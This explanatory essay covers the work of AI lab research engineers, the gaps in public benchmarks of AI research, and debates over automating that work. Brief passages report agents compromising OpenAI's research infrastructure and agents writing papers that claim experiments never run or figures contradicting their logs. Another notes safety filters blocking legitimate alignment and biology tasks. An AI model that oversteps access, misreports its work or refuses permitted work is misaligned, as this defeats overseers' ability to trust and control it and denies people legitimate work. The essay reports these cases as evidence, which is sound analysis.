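# Frontier AI development skills that public benchmarks do not measure, and how far AI can replace lab engineers

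## What research engineers at an AI lab do

A research engineer at an AI lab builds, runs and debugs the systems and experiments used to make the lab's models. At companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, these are frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability of their time. These companies now give a growing part of the work to agents, which are language models that act over many steps by running code and using tools. People disagree about how far agents can replace the engineers. Public benchmarks, the published sets of tasks that outsiders use to compare models, do not resolve this disagreement because they test only part of the job.

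Job titles do not clearly separate research engineers from researchers. In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work, and one of them described most positions in the field as "a combination of research and engineering whether or not that's actually your title". *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's report on its own use of agents, calls everyone in the company's research organization a "researcher", including staff who build infrastructure or manage projects, so its figures about researchers also cover engineers.

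The work varies widely in how easy it is to judge. Suppose an engineer wants a small training script that takes ten minutes on one machine to finish in five with the same result. The goal is clear, each attempt takes minutes, and she can tell whether she has succeeded by timing the script and checking its output. Now suppose that three weeks into a training run on thousands of chips, the model's prediction error starts to rise when it should be falling. The cause could be a faulty chip, a batch of garbled text, a bug introduced last week, or a setting that worked at small scale but fails at large scale. She can go back to a saved copy from two days ago, change something, or wait to see whether the error comes down by itself. Any of these may waste a lot of computing time, and she will probably never find out what the others would have done.

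### From raw data to a released model

Labs seldom publish the recipes behind their most competitive models, so a small open model gives a better view of the stages of development. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes how a team at the Zhongguancun Academy and the Zhongguancun Institute of Artificial Intelligence trained a language model with 7.39 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The team released the model along with its data recipes, code and logs. ZGCM-1 is far smaller than a frontier model, which makes most things easier, but the order of work is much the same.

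The team first collected web pages, scientific papers, program code, mathematics and worked reasoning, each of which needed different processing. Engineers had to extract text from scanned papers, keep formulas intact within sentences, and remove clutter from code repositories without losing the documentation. To decide how much of each source to use, the team ran proxy experiments, which are small training runs that help predict what a change will do at full scale. It trained a model with 0.3 billion parameters on about 30 billion tokens (word fragments), checked the results for knowledge, code and mathematics, and adjusted the mixture.

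One idea was to show the model simple documents before complicated ones. Complexity of wording was an easy way to estimate difficulty in ordinary prose but a poor one in code and mathematics, so the team sorted only the prose. It also threw out the documents rated most complex, which were usually garbled text. In a test at 7 billion parameters, this ordering lowered prediction error on code and mathematics and raised it slightly on general text. The team accepted the trade-off because it cared most about code and mathematics, but it warned that the large gain on code suggested only that the ordering helped and was not a reliable measure of how much. A script can compute these errors, but the team had to judge which ones mattered and which to distrust.

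The engineers also had to choose the model's architecture. They trained several candidates on 10 billion tokens each, using eight chips. One candidate, in which most layers use only nearby text and about one in six uses the whole text, matched the standard design's prediction error (1.93) and ran fastest, at 9,566 tokens per second per chip. A variant with more whole-text layers reached 1.92 but was slightly slower. The team chose the faster design, which required judging that the extra speed mattered more than a 0.01 difference in error and that the comparison would still hold in a run several hundred times as long.

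That run was pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token, and it used about 4.2 trillion tokens. Some of the engineering resembled the small script. The team did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, measured the effect, and credited the change with a speedup of about 1.5 times. But low precision can make a long run diverge, meaning that the values inside the model grow out of control and training fails. The team had to add a correction to limit extreme values. Managing runs also becomes a separate job at larger scale. Owen's interviewees who worked on small experiments barely mentioned it as a separate task, while those involved with large ones described it as a significant challenge. One of them painstakingly kept a spreadsheet of training jobs.

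A shorter phase called mid-training followed. It used 600 billion tokens, with more reasoning, instructions and records of agents at work, in texts of increasing length. Post-training then turns a text predictor into a system that follows instructions and completes tasks. For this stage, the ZGCM team fine-tuned its model on worked examples that the team had verified by running them. Frontier labs also rely on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks in isolated software environments, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely. Engineers build those environments and have to keep them secure. In July 2026, after OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service that hosted such environments and restored it with heavy restrictions. The amount of reinforcement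 learning fell sharply while teams reworked their setups.

Engineers evaluate a model throughout development. The ZGCM team wrote a set of quick diagnostic tests to do this before using 20 standard benchmarks. To release its model, the team only had to publish files. Engineers at a commercial lab must also serve the model by keeping the machines that answer users' requests fast and available. Someone must also decide whether the model is ready, and according to OpenAI, people there still decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system as of September 2026.

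Most of Owen's interviewees considered choosing what to investigate vital, though it took little dedicated time, while engineering and debugging took a lot. A bug in the middle of an experiment starts a smaller investigation with its own guesses and tests, and one participant estimated that a fairly complex method takes about five rounds of debugging. These accounts date from 2024, before agents wrote most of the code at some labs, so the time spent on each task has surely changed since. It is less clear whether the importance of each task has changed too.

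### Epoch AI's list of tasks

Tracking how much of this work AI can do requires a list of the tasks involved. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, proposed one in June 2026 in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. O\*NET is a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. Its closest match for this work is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", whose first task is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". That description covers both the small script and the failing run, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

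The post's authors, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, compiled more than sixty tasks from a literature review and brainstorming, in six categories:

- Decide: what to work on, what to continue, and where to put people and computing power.
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications.
- Build: code and datasets.
- Run: training and evaluation runs, hardware, and the service to users.
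- Analyze: experiments, models, deployment and outside work.
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions.

Each category is split further wherever parts of a task might plausibly be automated at very different times. Under "run", for instance, monitoring a training run is separate from keeping the hardware healthy and from keeping the service to users reliable. The breakdown is meant to be most precise for tasks that call for research judgment, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular post-training recipe. This judgment, often called "research taste", is skill in choosing problems and experiments, deciding which results to trust and knowing when to stop.

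Speeding up the small script falls almost entirely under "build". The failing run starts under "run", but handling it also requires the engineer to analyze logs, build a patch, decide whether to go back to the saved copy, and explain her actions to several worried colleagues.

For every task the authors also rated how far current AI automates it, on this scale:

| Rating | What AI does | What the person does |
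|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | All of the work |
| 1 | Helps marginally, with lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Works much as before |
| 2 | Assists, with real speedups on parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates, doing large chunks | Directs closely, makes the calls, joins the pieces |
| 4 | Leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course, approves the output |
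| 5 | Works autonomously from end to end | Little or nothing |

The ratings are the authors' own judgment, and they call the method "quite subjective". The step from level 4 to level 5 matters most for the question of replacement. At level 4 the AI is still assisting, however much it does, because a person supervises and approves its work. At level 5, the top of the scale, the AI replaces the engineer because it needs no one to direct, correct or approve its work. Headlines can obscure this difference. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* in September 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, which is level 4. Claude had not reached level 5 in any of the work that Anthropic measured.

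Anthropic used Epoch's scale but its own list of tasks. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 entries at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. OpenAI reports how often agents succeed at the kinds of task on Epoch's list, but it gives no automation levels, as Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. The two companies' percentages therefore measure different things and should not be compared directly.

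Pistillo and colleagues observe that the list includes decisions such as which experiment to run next and what to ship to the main model, but no safety-critical ones such as whether to relax the monitoring of agents. Epoch acknowledges that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, which a list of human tasks would not capture. A simple count of automated tasks also does not account for Owen's finding that some of the briefest work matters most.

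### Tacit knowledge

Some of what an engineer knows would not appear on any task list. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such know-how tacit knowledge, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied groups of physicists who were trying to copy a new gas laser, the TEA laser. He reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that none had managed it from published articles alone, and that every group that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who already had a working laser. Those people could have put some of what they passed on in a manual, but they had kept it back or had not realized that it mattered. Other know-how is hard to put into words at all. For example, a cyclist can balance without being able to explain how, and a written explanation would not keep a beginner upright.

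Fixing a large training run that fails probably takes both knowledge that engineers could write down and knowledge that may be harder to put into words. One of Owen's interviewees stressed that much of their work would never appear in a typical research paper, because it consisted of dealing with problems in large computing clusters. Another had reverse-engineered the hardware design of chips to write faster code for them. An engineer could write such things down for an AI agent to read. She may find it harder to pass on her sense of which wobbles in the error curve are harmless. She might be able to state a rule if pressed, or she might be relying on the many curves she has seen. Even if she can't state a rule, AI might be able to acquire the skill, since models also learn from examples.

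### What it can mean to replace an engineer

Owen notes from the economic literature that technology generally automates tasks rather than whole occupations. It may take over a task completely, make the worker faster at it, or lower the skill it requires, while the rest of the job stays the same. "Replacing an engineer" is therefore ambiguous, because it can mean doing a task, carrying out a project or filling a post.

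An agent does a task when someone gives it a defined piece of work and gets back a usable result. Speeding up the small script and finding the faulty chip once the engineer suspects there is one are both tasks in this sense. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out such well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

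Carrying a project means getting from an open question to a result that others can rely on. The engineer has to choose the experiments, notice when last week's result was wrong, and decide when to stop. Epoch contrasts fine-tuning a small model with coordinating five projects at once, in a million lines of code, with no clear criterion of success. An agent could do every task in a project well and still not carry the project, if a person has to connect the tasks. Company-wide averages can also mislead, by understating automation. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people may remain involved in most of a lab's work on average while AI already leads every task in one line of research.

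An engineer's post also includes being on call when a large run fails at night, taking up problems that nobody assigned, answering colleagues' questions, and having the authority to stop a run that has already cost a lot of money. Pistillo and colleagues consider the handover of AI development complete only when agents have both the capability and the authority to do the work, review it and make the decisions. Labs grant that authority, so a person could keep a post well after an agent became able to fill it. A lab could also need fewer engineers without an agent filling any post, because each remaining engineer gets more done.

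An internal OpenAI poll comes close to this last sense but does not fully meet it. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the company's newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. But the researchers were choosing between helpers, and they would still have directed the work in either case.

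## What public benchmarks score and what they leave out

Public benchmarks mostly test whether an agent can do a task. They rarely show whether it can complete a project, and they don't show whether it could do an engineer's whole job. Outsiders need a fixed task and a fixed scoring rule to compare models fairly, and much of an engineer's work has neither.

### The parts of a benchmark

Developers of a research-engineering benchmark must set the task, starting code, computing power, time limit and grader before any model begins. Vals AI, a company that tests models, built the *Vals RSI Index* (2026) to measure how well agents do the research behind the next model. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors. A task from the index shows what each of these five elements is for.

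The agent starts with a working program that trains a small language model on Wikipedia text, and it may change the program to make the trained model predict text better. It has 24 hours, one H100 (a chip widely used for AI training) and no internet access. It can check its progress on 100 megabytes of text. Vals AI then trains the final program from scratch three times, for half an hour each, tests the results on another 100 megabytes that the agent never saw, and uses the middle result as the score. The hidden text prevents an agent from winning by tailoring its program to the text it can check against, and the repeated training reduces the effect of one lucky run.

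The result is in bits per byte, roughly the number of bits needed to store each byte of the text after compressing it with the model's predictions. Lower is better. The starting program scores 1.370. In late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 lowered this to 0.823, the best of 27 models, at a cost of $294. OpenAI's older GPT-5.4 reached only 1.013.

Vals AI then converts each result to a scale on which 0 is the starting program, 0.5 is a reference result and 1 is the theoretical best. Fable 5.2 scored 0.54, which beats the human reference for this task, a model from a 2019 paper. A research engineer with the same chip, the same day to work and the methods published in the seven years since would probably beat it too.

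Speeding up a small training script is the same kind of work, and the agent never has to decide whether predicting Wikipedia text is worth a day's work.

### The main benchmarks and their scores

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, released RE-Bench in November 2024. Its seven tasks include speeding up a training script and predicting good settings for a larger training run from smaller ones. The AI agent gets code that works poorly, a description of the goal and a way to score its attempts. METR also had human experts try the same tasks for eight hours each, a comparison that benchmarks still rarely include. The agents led after two hours and the experts narrowly overtook them by eight, but those agents ran on models from 2024. METR later added the RE-Bench tasks to a larger collection, and by February 2026 that collection had few tasks left that were too hard for the best models.

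OpenAI's MLE-bench, also from 2024, uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. The organizers of each competition had already chosen the data and the measure of accuracy. The agent trains a model and submits its predictions, and a program checks whether the predictions would have won a medal against the original entrants. By January 2026, an agent called ML-Master 2.0 was winning medals in 56 percent of the competitions.

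CORE-Bench (2024), made by a team at Princeton University, tests whether agents can reproduce published research. The agent gets a paper's code and data, has to make the code run, and answers questions about the output. Scores can depend heavily on the grading and on the scaffold, meaning the software and instructions around a model that let it work as an agent. On the hardest version, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42 percent with the team's own scaffold and 78 percent with Anthropic's. When the team then checked the failures by hand, it found that the grader had marked correct answers wrong, and the score rose to 95 percent. The team declared the benchmark solved in December 2025.

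OpenAI's PaperBench (2025) is harder because the agent has to reproduce the main results of a machine-learning paper without the authors' code. It covers 20 papers, which OpenAI and the papers' authors broke down into more than 8,000 small requirements. A language model checks the agent's work against them. The best agent scored 21 percent in April 2025, but that result is too old to be good evidence about current models.

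When an agent reproduces a paper, the result it should reach is already known. AIRS-Bench, which researchers at Meta released in early 2026, leaves more open. The agent gets a problem, a dataset and a measure of success from a recent paper, but no code to start from. In the first results, agents beat the best published result on four of the 20 tasks and fell short on the other 16.

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents choose what to try. It gave six agents 18 machine-learning problems, on subjects such as fairness, privacy and learning from little data. Each agent started from an established method and had 100 steps to improve it, where a step is one test run of at most 40 minutes on one chip. The benchmark's own software edited the code and ran the experiments in the same way for every agent, so the agents differed only in how they picked the next thing to try. The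 best agent scored 0.193, averaged over the tasks. On a task measured by accuracy, that would be a rise from, say, 60 percent to 79 percent. A much simpler agent, which kept any change that helped and discarded the rest, scored within 0.001 of the best agent.

All six agents ran on GPT-5.4, which did far worse than the newest models on the Wikipedia task, so 0.193 probably understates what agents could do on these problems by late 2026. The four tasks in the Vals RSI Index give a more current picture:

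| Task | Starting point | Reference | Best result, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compress 100 megabytes of Wikipedia | 2.92 bits per byte | 1.244, a published compressor | 1.251, Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Train a small language model | 1.370 bits per byte | 0.850, a 2019 paper | 0.823, Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Improve an AI judge of web apps | 50% agreement with the correct grades | 93.6%, two human annotators | 81.5%, GPT-6 Sol |
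| Post-train a model for financial research | 35.4% of questions | 59.4%, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 | 44.5%, Claude Opus 5.5 |

Agents did best where they could measure progress easily and exactly. In the third task, they had to find out how a weak model went wrong as a judge, and the scores they saw while working were noisy. Qwen 3.8 Max got noticeably different scores when it submitted the same judge twice, so it began submitting unchanged copies to estimate the noise. Newer models were not reliably better on this task, and Claude Opus 4.5 beat Claude Opus 5.

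Post-training had the worst results. Only seven of the 27 models improved the model they started from, and 18 made it worse. GPT-6 Astra's version got better at narrow exercises in arithmetic and financial modeling, but its score on the full task rose by less than 0.1 percentage points. Claude Fable 5.1 trained two candidates, found that neither gave better answers, and came fourth by submitting the original model with better instructions. That choice seems to show a little research judgment, and the benchmark could reward it only because it had a hidden test to confirm that the choice was right.

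### METR's time horizon

Scores on different benchmarks can't be combined into a trend, since 20 percent on one may be harder to reach than 80 percent on another. METR instead measures every task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this let METR put three sets of tasks on one scale, from snippets of software work that take a person between one and 30 seconds up to RE-Bench's eight-hour problems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current method, which fits a curve for each model relating human time to the model's chance of success. The model's time horizon is the human task length at which that chance is 50 percent.

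Suppose a model solves 94 percent of the tasks that take a person 15 minutes, 80 percent of the one-hour tasks, half of the four-hour tasks and 20 percent of the 16-hour tasks. These results lie on the curve

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Here h is four hours and k is 1. The model itself may need only ten minutes for a four-hour task. And someone who wants it to succeed four times out of five has to keep to tasks of about an hour.

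To find h, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Suppose METR tests a better model, but the longest tasks in the collection take 16 hours and there are only five of them. With k still at 1, a model with a 100-hour horizon would have an 86 percent chance of solving each one, and a model with a 300-hour horizon would have a 95 percent chance. Either could easily solve all five, so the results would show that the model is very good but leave its horizon uncertain by a factor of three or more.

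In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged its task collection from 170 tasks to 228 and doubled the number that take people eight hours or more, to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. When it then tested Claude Opus 4.6, its confidence interval for the model's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, which quoted METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". A critical post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, attributed the wide interval to the small number of long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said that models could solve almost everything even in the enlarged collection and that METR would have to design longer tasks.

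Longer tasks are expensive to calibrate. If METR wanted 50 new tasks of 32 hours each and two people to attempt every one, it would need 3,200 hours of skilled work. At $150 an hour that is $480,000, before paying anyone to write the tasks. Calibration also takes months, and models improve in the meantime. In an Epoch AI podcast, the engineer Tom Adamczewski said this happened with MirrorCode, a benchmark Epoch developed with METR in which the agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. He had expected this to be very hard, but models mastered many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out, including one that he guessed would take an experienced engineer several weeks. His colleague Greg Burnham was less troubled by saturation, because people still learn something new from a test that every model passes.

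On November 20, 2026, METR published a new version with tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. The update's title, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

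An agent with a one-week horizon can't necessarily do a week of an engineer's job. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points to METR's own list of ways its original tasks differed from real work. A program could score all of them, none involved other agents, few required careful use of a scarce resource, and few punished mistakes. An engineer handling a failing run shares a cluster with colleagues, and one bad decision can waste days of computation on thousands of chips. Witkin concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, because well-specified tasks are a large part of an engineer's day and the graph shows agents taking on longer and longer ones. But it can't show how much of the job consists of such tasks.

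### Coverage of Epoch's task list

The table below uses Epoch's list of research tasks to check this part by part. "Partly" means that an agent does some of the work on a small scale, or does the work with little effect on its score. The marks are judgments based on each benchmark's design, and a few could reasonably be different. Three categories have more than one row because the benchmarks treat their parts very differently.

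| Work | RE-Bench | MLE-bench | PaperBench | CORE-Bench | AIRS-Bench | FML-bench | Vals AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide: which goals to pursue | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Decide: what to try next for a given goal | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Partly | Covered | Covered |
| Design: ideas and specifications | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Covered | Covered | Covered |
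| Build: code | Covered | Covered | Covered | Partly | Covered | Partly | Covered |
| Build: datasets | Absent | Absent | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly |
| Run: training and evaluation runs | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Absent | Partly |
| Run: hardware and the service to users | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Analyze: results | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
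| Communicate: findings and decisions | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Public benchmarks cover writing code well, but they barely cover live operations, choosing goals or working with other people. The marks for running experiments are generous, because they count starting a half-hour job on one chip and reading the result, which gives an agent no practice in watching thousands of chips for three weeks. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) found a similar pattern. It reported that benchmarks concentrated on software engineering and neglected generating and ranking research ideas, and that there was little data on how well AI helps to monitor and repair training runs.

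These benchmarks cover only one of the two examples from an engineer's work. Several contain a task very like speeding up a small script, but none contains anything like a large run whose prediction error has started to rise.

### Why the gaps exist

Public benchmarks leave out large runs partly because of their cost. If the failing run uses 2,000 chips and has been going for three weeks, it has consumed about a million chip-hours, some 40,000 times what an agent gets in the Wikipedia task. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $2 million, and giving each of 27 models its own would cost $54 million. With only one run per model, the results would still depend a lot on luck. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) lists the cost of realistic computing power, which makes some tests impractical, as one of the two main obstacles to benchmarks of AI research.

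A cheaper test would give an agent the saved logs of a failed run and ask what went wrong. This would test whether the agent can diagnose the problem but not whether it can fix it, because the agent could not go back to a saved copy, lower a setting and see what happened. Keeping hardware working and a service available is even harder to test in a benchmark, since the work is largely noticing problems that nobody has pointed out in a system other people are using.

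Secrecy is Epoch's other obstacle. The labs have the best records of failing runs and good commercial reasons not to publish them. Even when a lab gives an outside evaluator access, secrecy can limit what the evaluator publishes. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR see internal evidence, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. A realistic benchmark built from a lab's incidents would reveal the same kind of information. Labs can run private tests on such material, and OpenAI has published success rates for agents that monitor its training runs, but outsiders can't repeat the measurement with another company's model.

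Choosing goals is hard to benchmark for a different reason. A lab may need months to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing, and it seldom learns what the same people would have achieved on something else, so a benchmark has no correct answers to score against. A benchmark maker could ask agents to guess which of several past projects succeeded, but the labs' failures are mostly unpublished, and a model may have read about the successes during training.

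Tasks without an answer key need skilled human graders, who are scarce and often disagree. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, the research firm SemiAnalysis reports that human experts agreed with each other only 71 percent of the time on a selected part of GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. With that much disagreement, a small difference between two models' scores means very little. Communication is hard to grade for the same reason, and also because a good status report depends on what colleagues already know and what they need to decide.

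These obstacles also affect training. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, notes that reinforcement learning has driven progress in code and mathematics because a program can check the answers. Labs find this method harder to use when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. So the parts of the job that are hardest to test may also be the ones models have had the least chance to learn. If so, public benchmark scores overstate how well agents would do the whole job, because the benchmarks test the parts that agents do best.

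Benchmark scores may still be evidence about skills that benchmarks don't test. In its post on benchmarks, Epoch notes that scores on very different tests tend to rise together, and gives two possible explanations. Companies may be working on every domain separately, for instance by buying training data for each, in which case high scores are weak evidence of ability at work that nobody has trained on or measured. Or the scores may reflect some general ability, a little like IQ in people, in which case skill at monitoring runs or choosing goals should rise too, even if nobody tests it. Epoch leaves the question open, and the answer affects how much we can infer about the table's empty rows from its covered ones.

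### Attempts to widen the tests

Several groups have built tests that each address one gap in public benchmarks. PostTrainBench and Curation-Bench cover post-training and data work, ARE-bench covers a lab's unwritten knowledge, and shadow evaluations cover the choice of experiments. Other groups have tried to change what a benchmark can measure.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR has tried to account for cost with a measure from July 2026 called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two through 82 improvements. METR estimated that each further one percent improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500,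 and that most of those hours went into ideas that failed. It then gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on an already fast record.

The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. The estimated horizon, the budget above which a person was better value than the model, ranged from zero to $3,300 across the six models. These models are now at least a generation old. The method seems likely to stay useful longer than these results, because it has no maximum score and counts the cost of experiments, which most benchmarks treat as free up to a limit.

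METR's November update came closer to testing judgment. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI and METR's staff scored them. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The design task is closer to an engineer's work, because designing evaluations is part of the job at every lab. It is also a harsh test, because being useful to METR is a high bar and the judges knew what they were looking for. Still, in the same update METR found no break in the exponential trend on longer tasks, so models that are very strong elsewhere lag on at least one measure of judgment. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who helped make CORE-Bench, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the result.

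Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, found a partial way to grade research that has no known answer. They asked ten scientists to propose 15 follow-ups to their own papers and to state what a good follow-up would have to show. The agent gets the original paper, its code and data, and these conditions, and writes a new paper. In about half of the problems, there is no single metric to improve, and the agent has to decide which experiment would answer the question. A language model then checks the new paper against the scientists' conditions and a second list of honesty criteria, such as whether every reported number appears in the logs.

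Scientists chose the goals for the nine agents, and none of the agents' 135 submissions met all the conditions. Honesty was a problem in 114 of them, most often because the paper described work that the agent had never done or gave figures that contradicted its own records. GPT-6 Astra passed the honesty check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed it. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its lead calls for some caution. The subjects are fields such as plasma physics, quantum computing and chemistry, with some machine learning for science, so the results bear only indirectly on a lab engineer's work. They do suggest that an engineer who handed over an open-ended investigation would have to check the agent's account of what it did as well as its conclusions.

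The broadest recent attempt is GDPx, which SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and AI, released in early November 2026. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including recursive self-improvement. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that 14 specialized partners helped make the tasks. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, these partners are startups that sell training data to AI companies. Such firms know what the labs are trying to teach their models, which helps make the tasks realistic, but they also have a commercial interest in showing that models still have a lot to learn.

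In GDPx, agents work in simulated workplaces, usually for up to eight hours, and often have to find the relevant information themselves. One finance task comes with about 2,000 files. At release, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12 percent. By November 26, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 16.4 percent. Kan and colleagues note that safety filters lowered some of these scores by blocking work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment.

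The totals are also a poor measure of self-improvement. All 11 fields count equally, so a model that solved every self-improvement task and failed everything else would score about 9 percent, and another model could rank first without solving any of those tasks.

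## Three views on how far AI can replace lab engineers

Public benchmarks cover only part of a research engineer's job, so people have to extrapolate to the rest. Anthropic and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect AI to pick up the untested skills much as it picked up coding. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think the untested skills are the hard ones, and that benchmark scores are poor evidence about them. Many people inside the labs say that AI multiplies what each engineer gets done, but that engineers still direct and check its work. The views overlap, and Anthropic holds parts of two of them.

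### What researchers expected in 2024

Owen interviewed eight researchers and engineers in 2024. All eight expected automation over the next five years to center on coding and debugging, not on forming hypotheses or analyzing results, but they disagreed about how far it would go. Two predicted that by 2029 agents would turn a plain-language description into working code and a finished experiment, which could cover half or more of their work. Two others expected only a modest effect, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20 to 50 percent an extremely optimistic upper bound. The remaining four expected helpful assistants that would rarely take over a whole task.

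The optimists were right about coding, though their prediction came true about three years earlier than they expected. The interviewees were less sure that AI could make code run faster, which is now one of the things agents do best. They thought AI could learn to monitor training runs fairly easily because the work is repetitive.

Owen showed them engineering tests then in development. Six thought that an AI able to pass such tests could automate a significant part of AI research. The other two objected that research depends on harder, more open-ended work. Agents have since become very good at the kind of engineering in those tests, but people still disagree about whether that skill is enough to automate a significant part of AI research.

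### The gap is closing

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in June 2026, argues that AI may take over the rest of the job. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Most progress in AI is incremental. People scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again.
2. Agents already do this kind of work well when someone else sets the goal.
3. Agents are much worse at choosing goals and judging results, but they are improving at this too. It may be one more capability that models lack for a while and then acquire.
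4. So, unless progress stalls, agents could come to develop their own successors.

Anthropic supports the first premise by pointing out that big ideas such as the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Incremental work fills most of the time between them, but it can still need judgment, as the ZGCM-1 team's choice of architecture did. So even if most progress is incremental, it doesn't follow that agents can do most of the work behind it.

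Anthropic explains the third premise by describing how its employees advance. A new employee gets a task, such as fixing a broken export button. A more experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and works out the method. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. According to Anthropic, Claude can now work out the method if a person supplies the goal, but a large gap remains in choosing goals.

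The evidence that this gap is closing is thin. In one internal Anthropic test, newer models proposed a better next step than the researcher's more often than older models did, but Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher went off course. Anthropic also notes that models used to fail at explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles, and then got good at both. It concedes that today's training methods might never produce the judgment of a great researcher, but considers a stall unlikely because every capability it can measure has followed the same curve so far. That won't persuade critics whose complaint is about abilities nobody can measure.

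A month earlier, Clark (2026) wrote in *Automating AI Research* that a model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two. He expected this to happen first with smaller models, since frontier models cost far more and depend on many people working extremely hard. Even if he is right, engineers at frontier labs might keep their jobs for some time after the first demonstration.

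Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast about AI, argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI research may need less of the missing judgment than people suppose. The philosopher Toby Ord had observed that AI can prove theorems but shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, without that ability. Mathematicians want to understand their subject as well as prove theorems, whereas AI labs mainly want methods that make training cheaper or models smarter and don't much care whether anyone understands why they work.

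His example is the Transformer. Before its inventors published it in 2017, many researchers had already seen that attention, a way for a model to relate distant parts of a text, could help with long sequences and make training easier to run in parallel. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and friend of Patel's, believes someone could have combined these ideas two years sooner. A very persistent agent that knows many neighboring fields might often find such combinations.

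However, it is much easier to see which pieces belonged together after someone has combined them. The comparison with mathematics also leaves out the difficulty of checking results. A computer can easily check a finished proof, and a correct proof stays correct. A training recipe that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and a lab can't afford to try a thousand recipes at full scale. Patel's argument works best if small experiments reliably predict large ones, or if agents can tell which small results to trust.

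### The AI Futures Project's forecast

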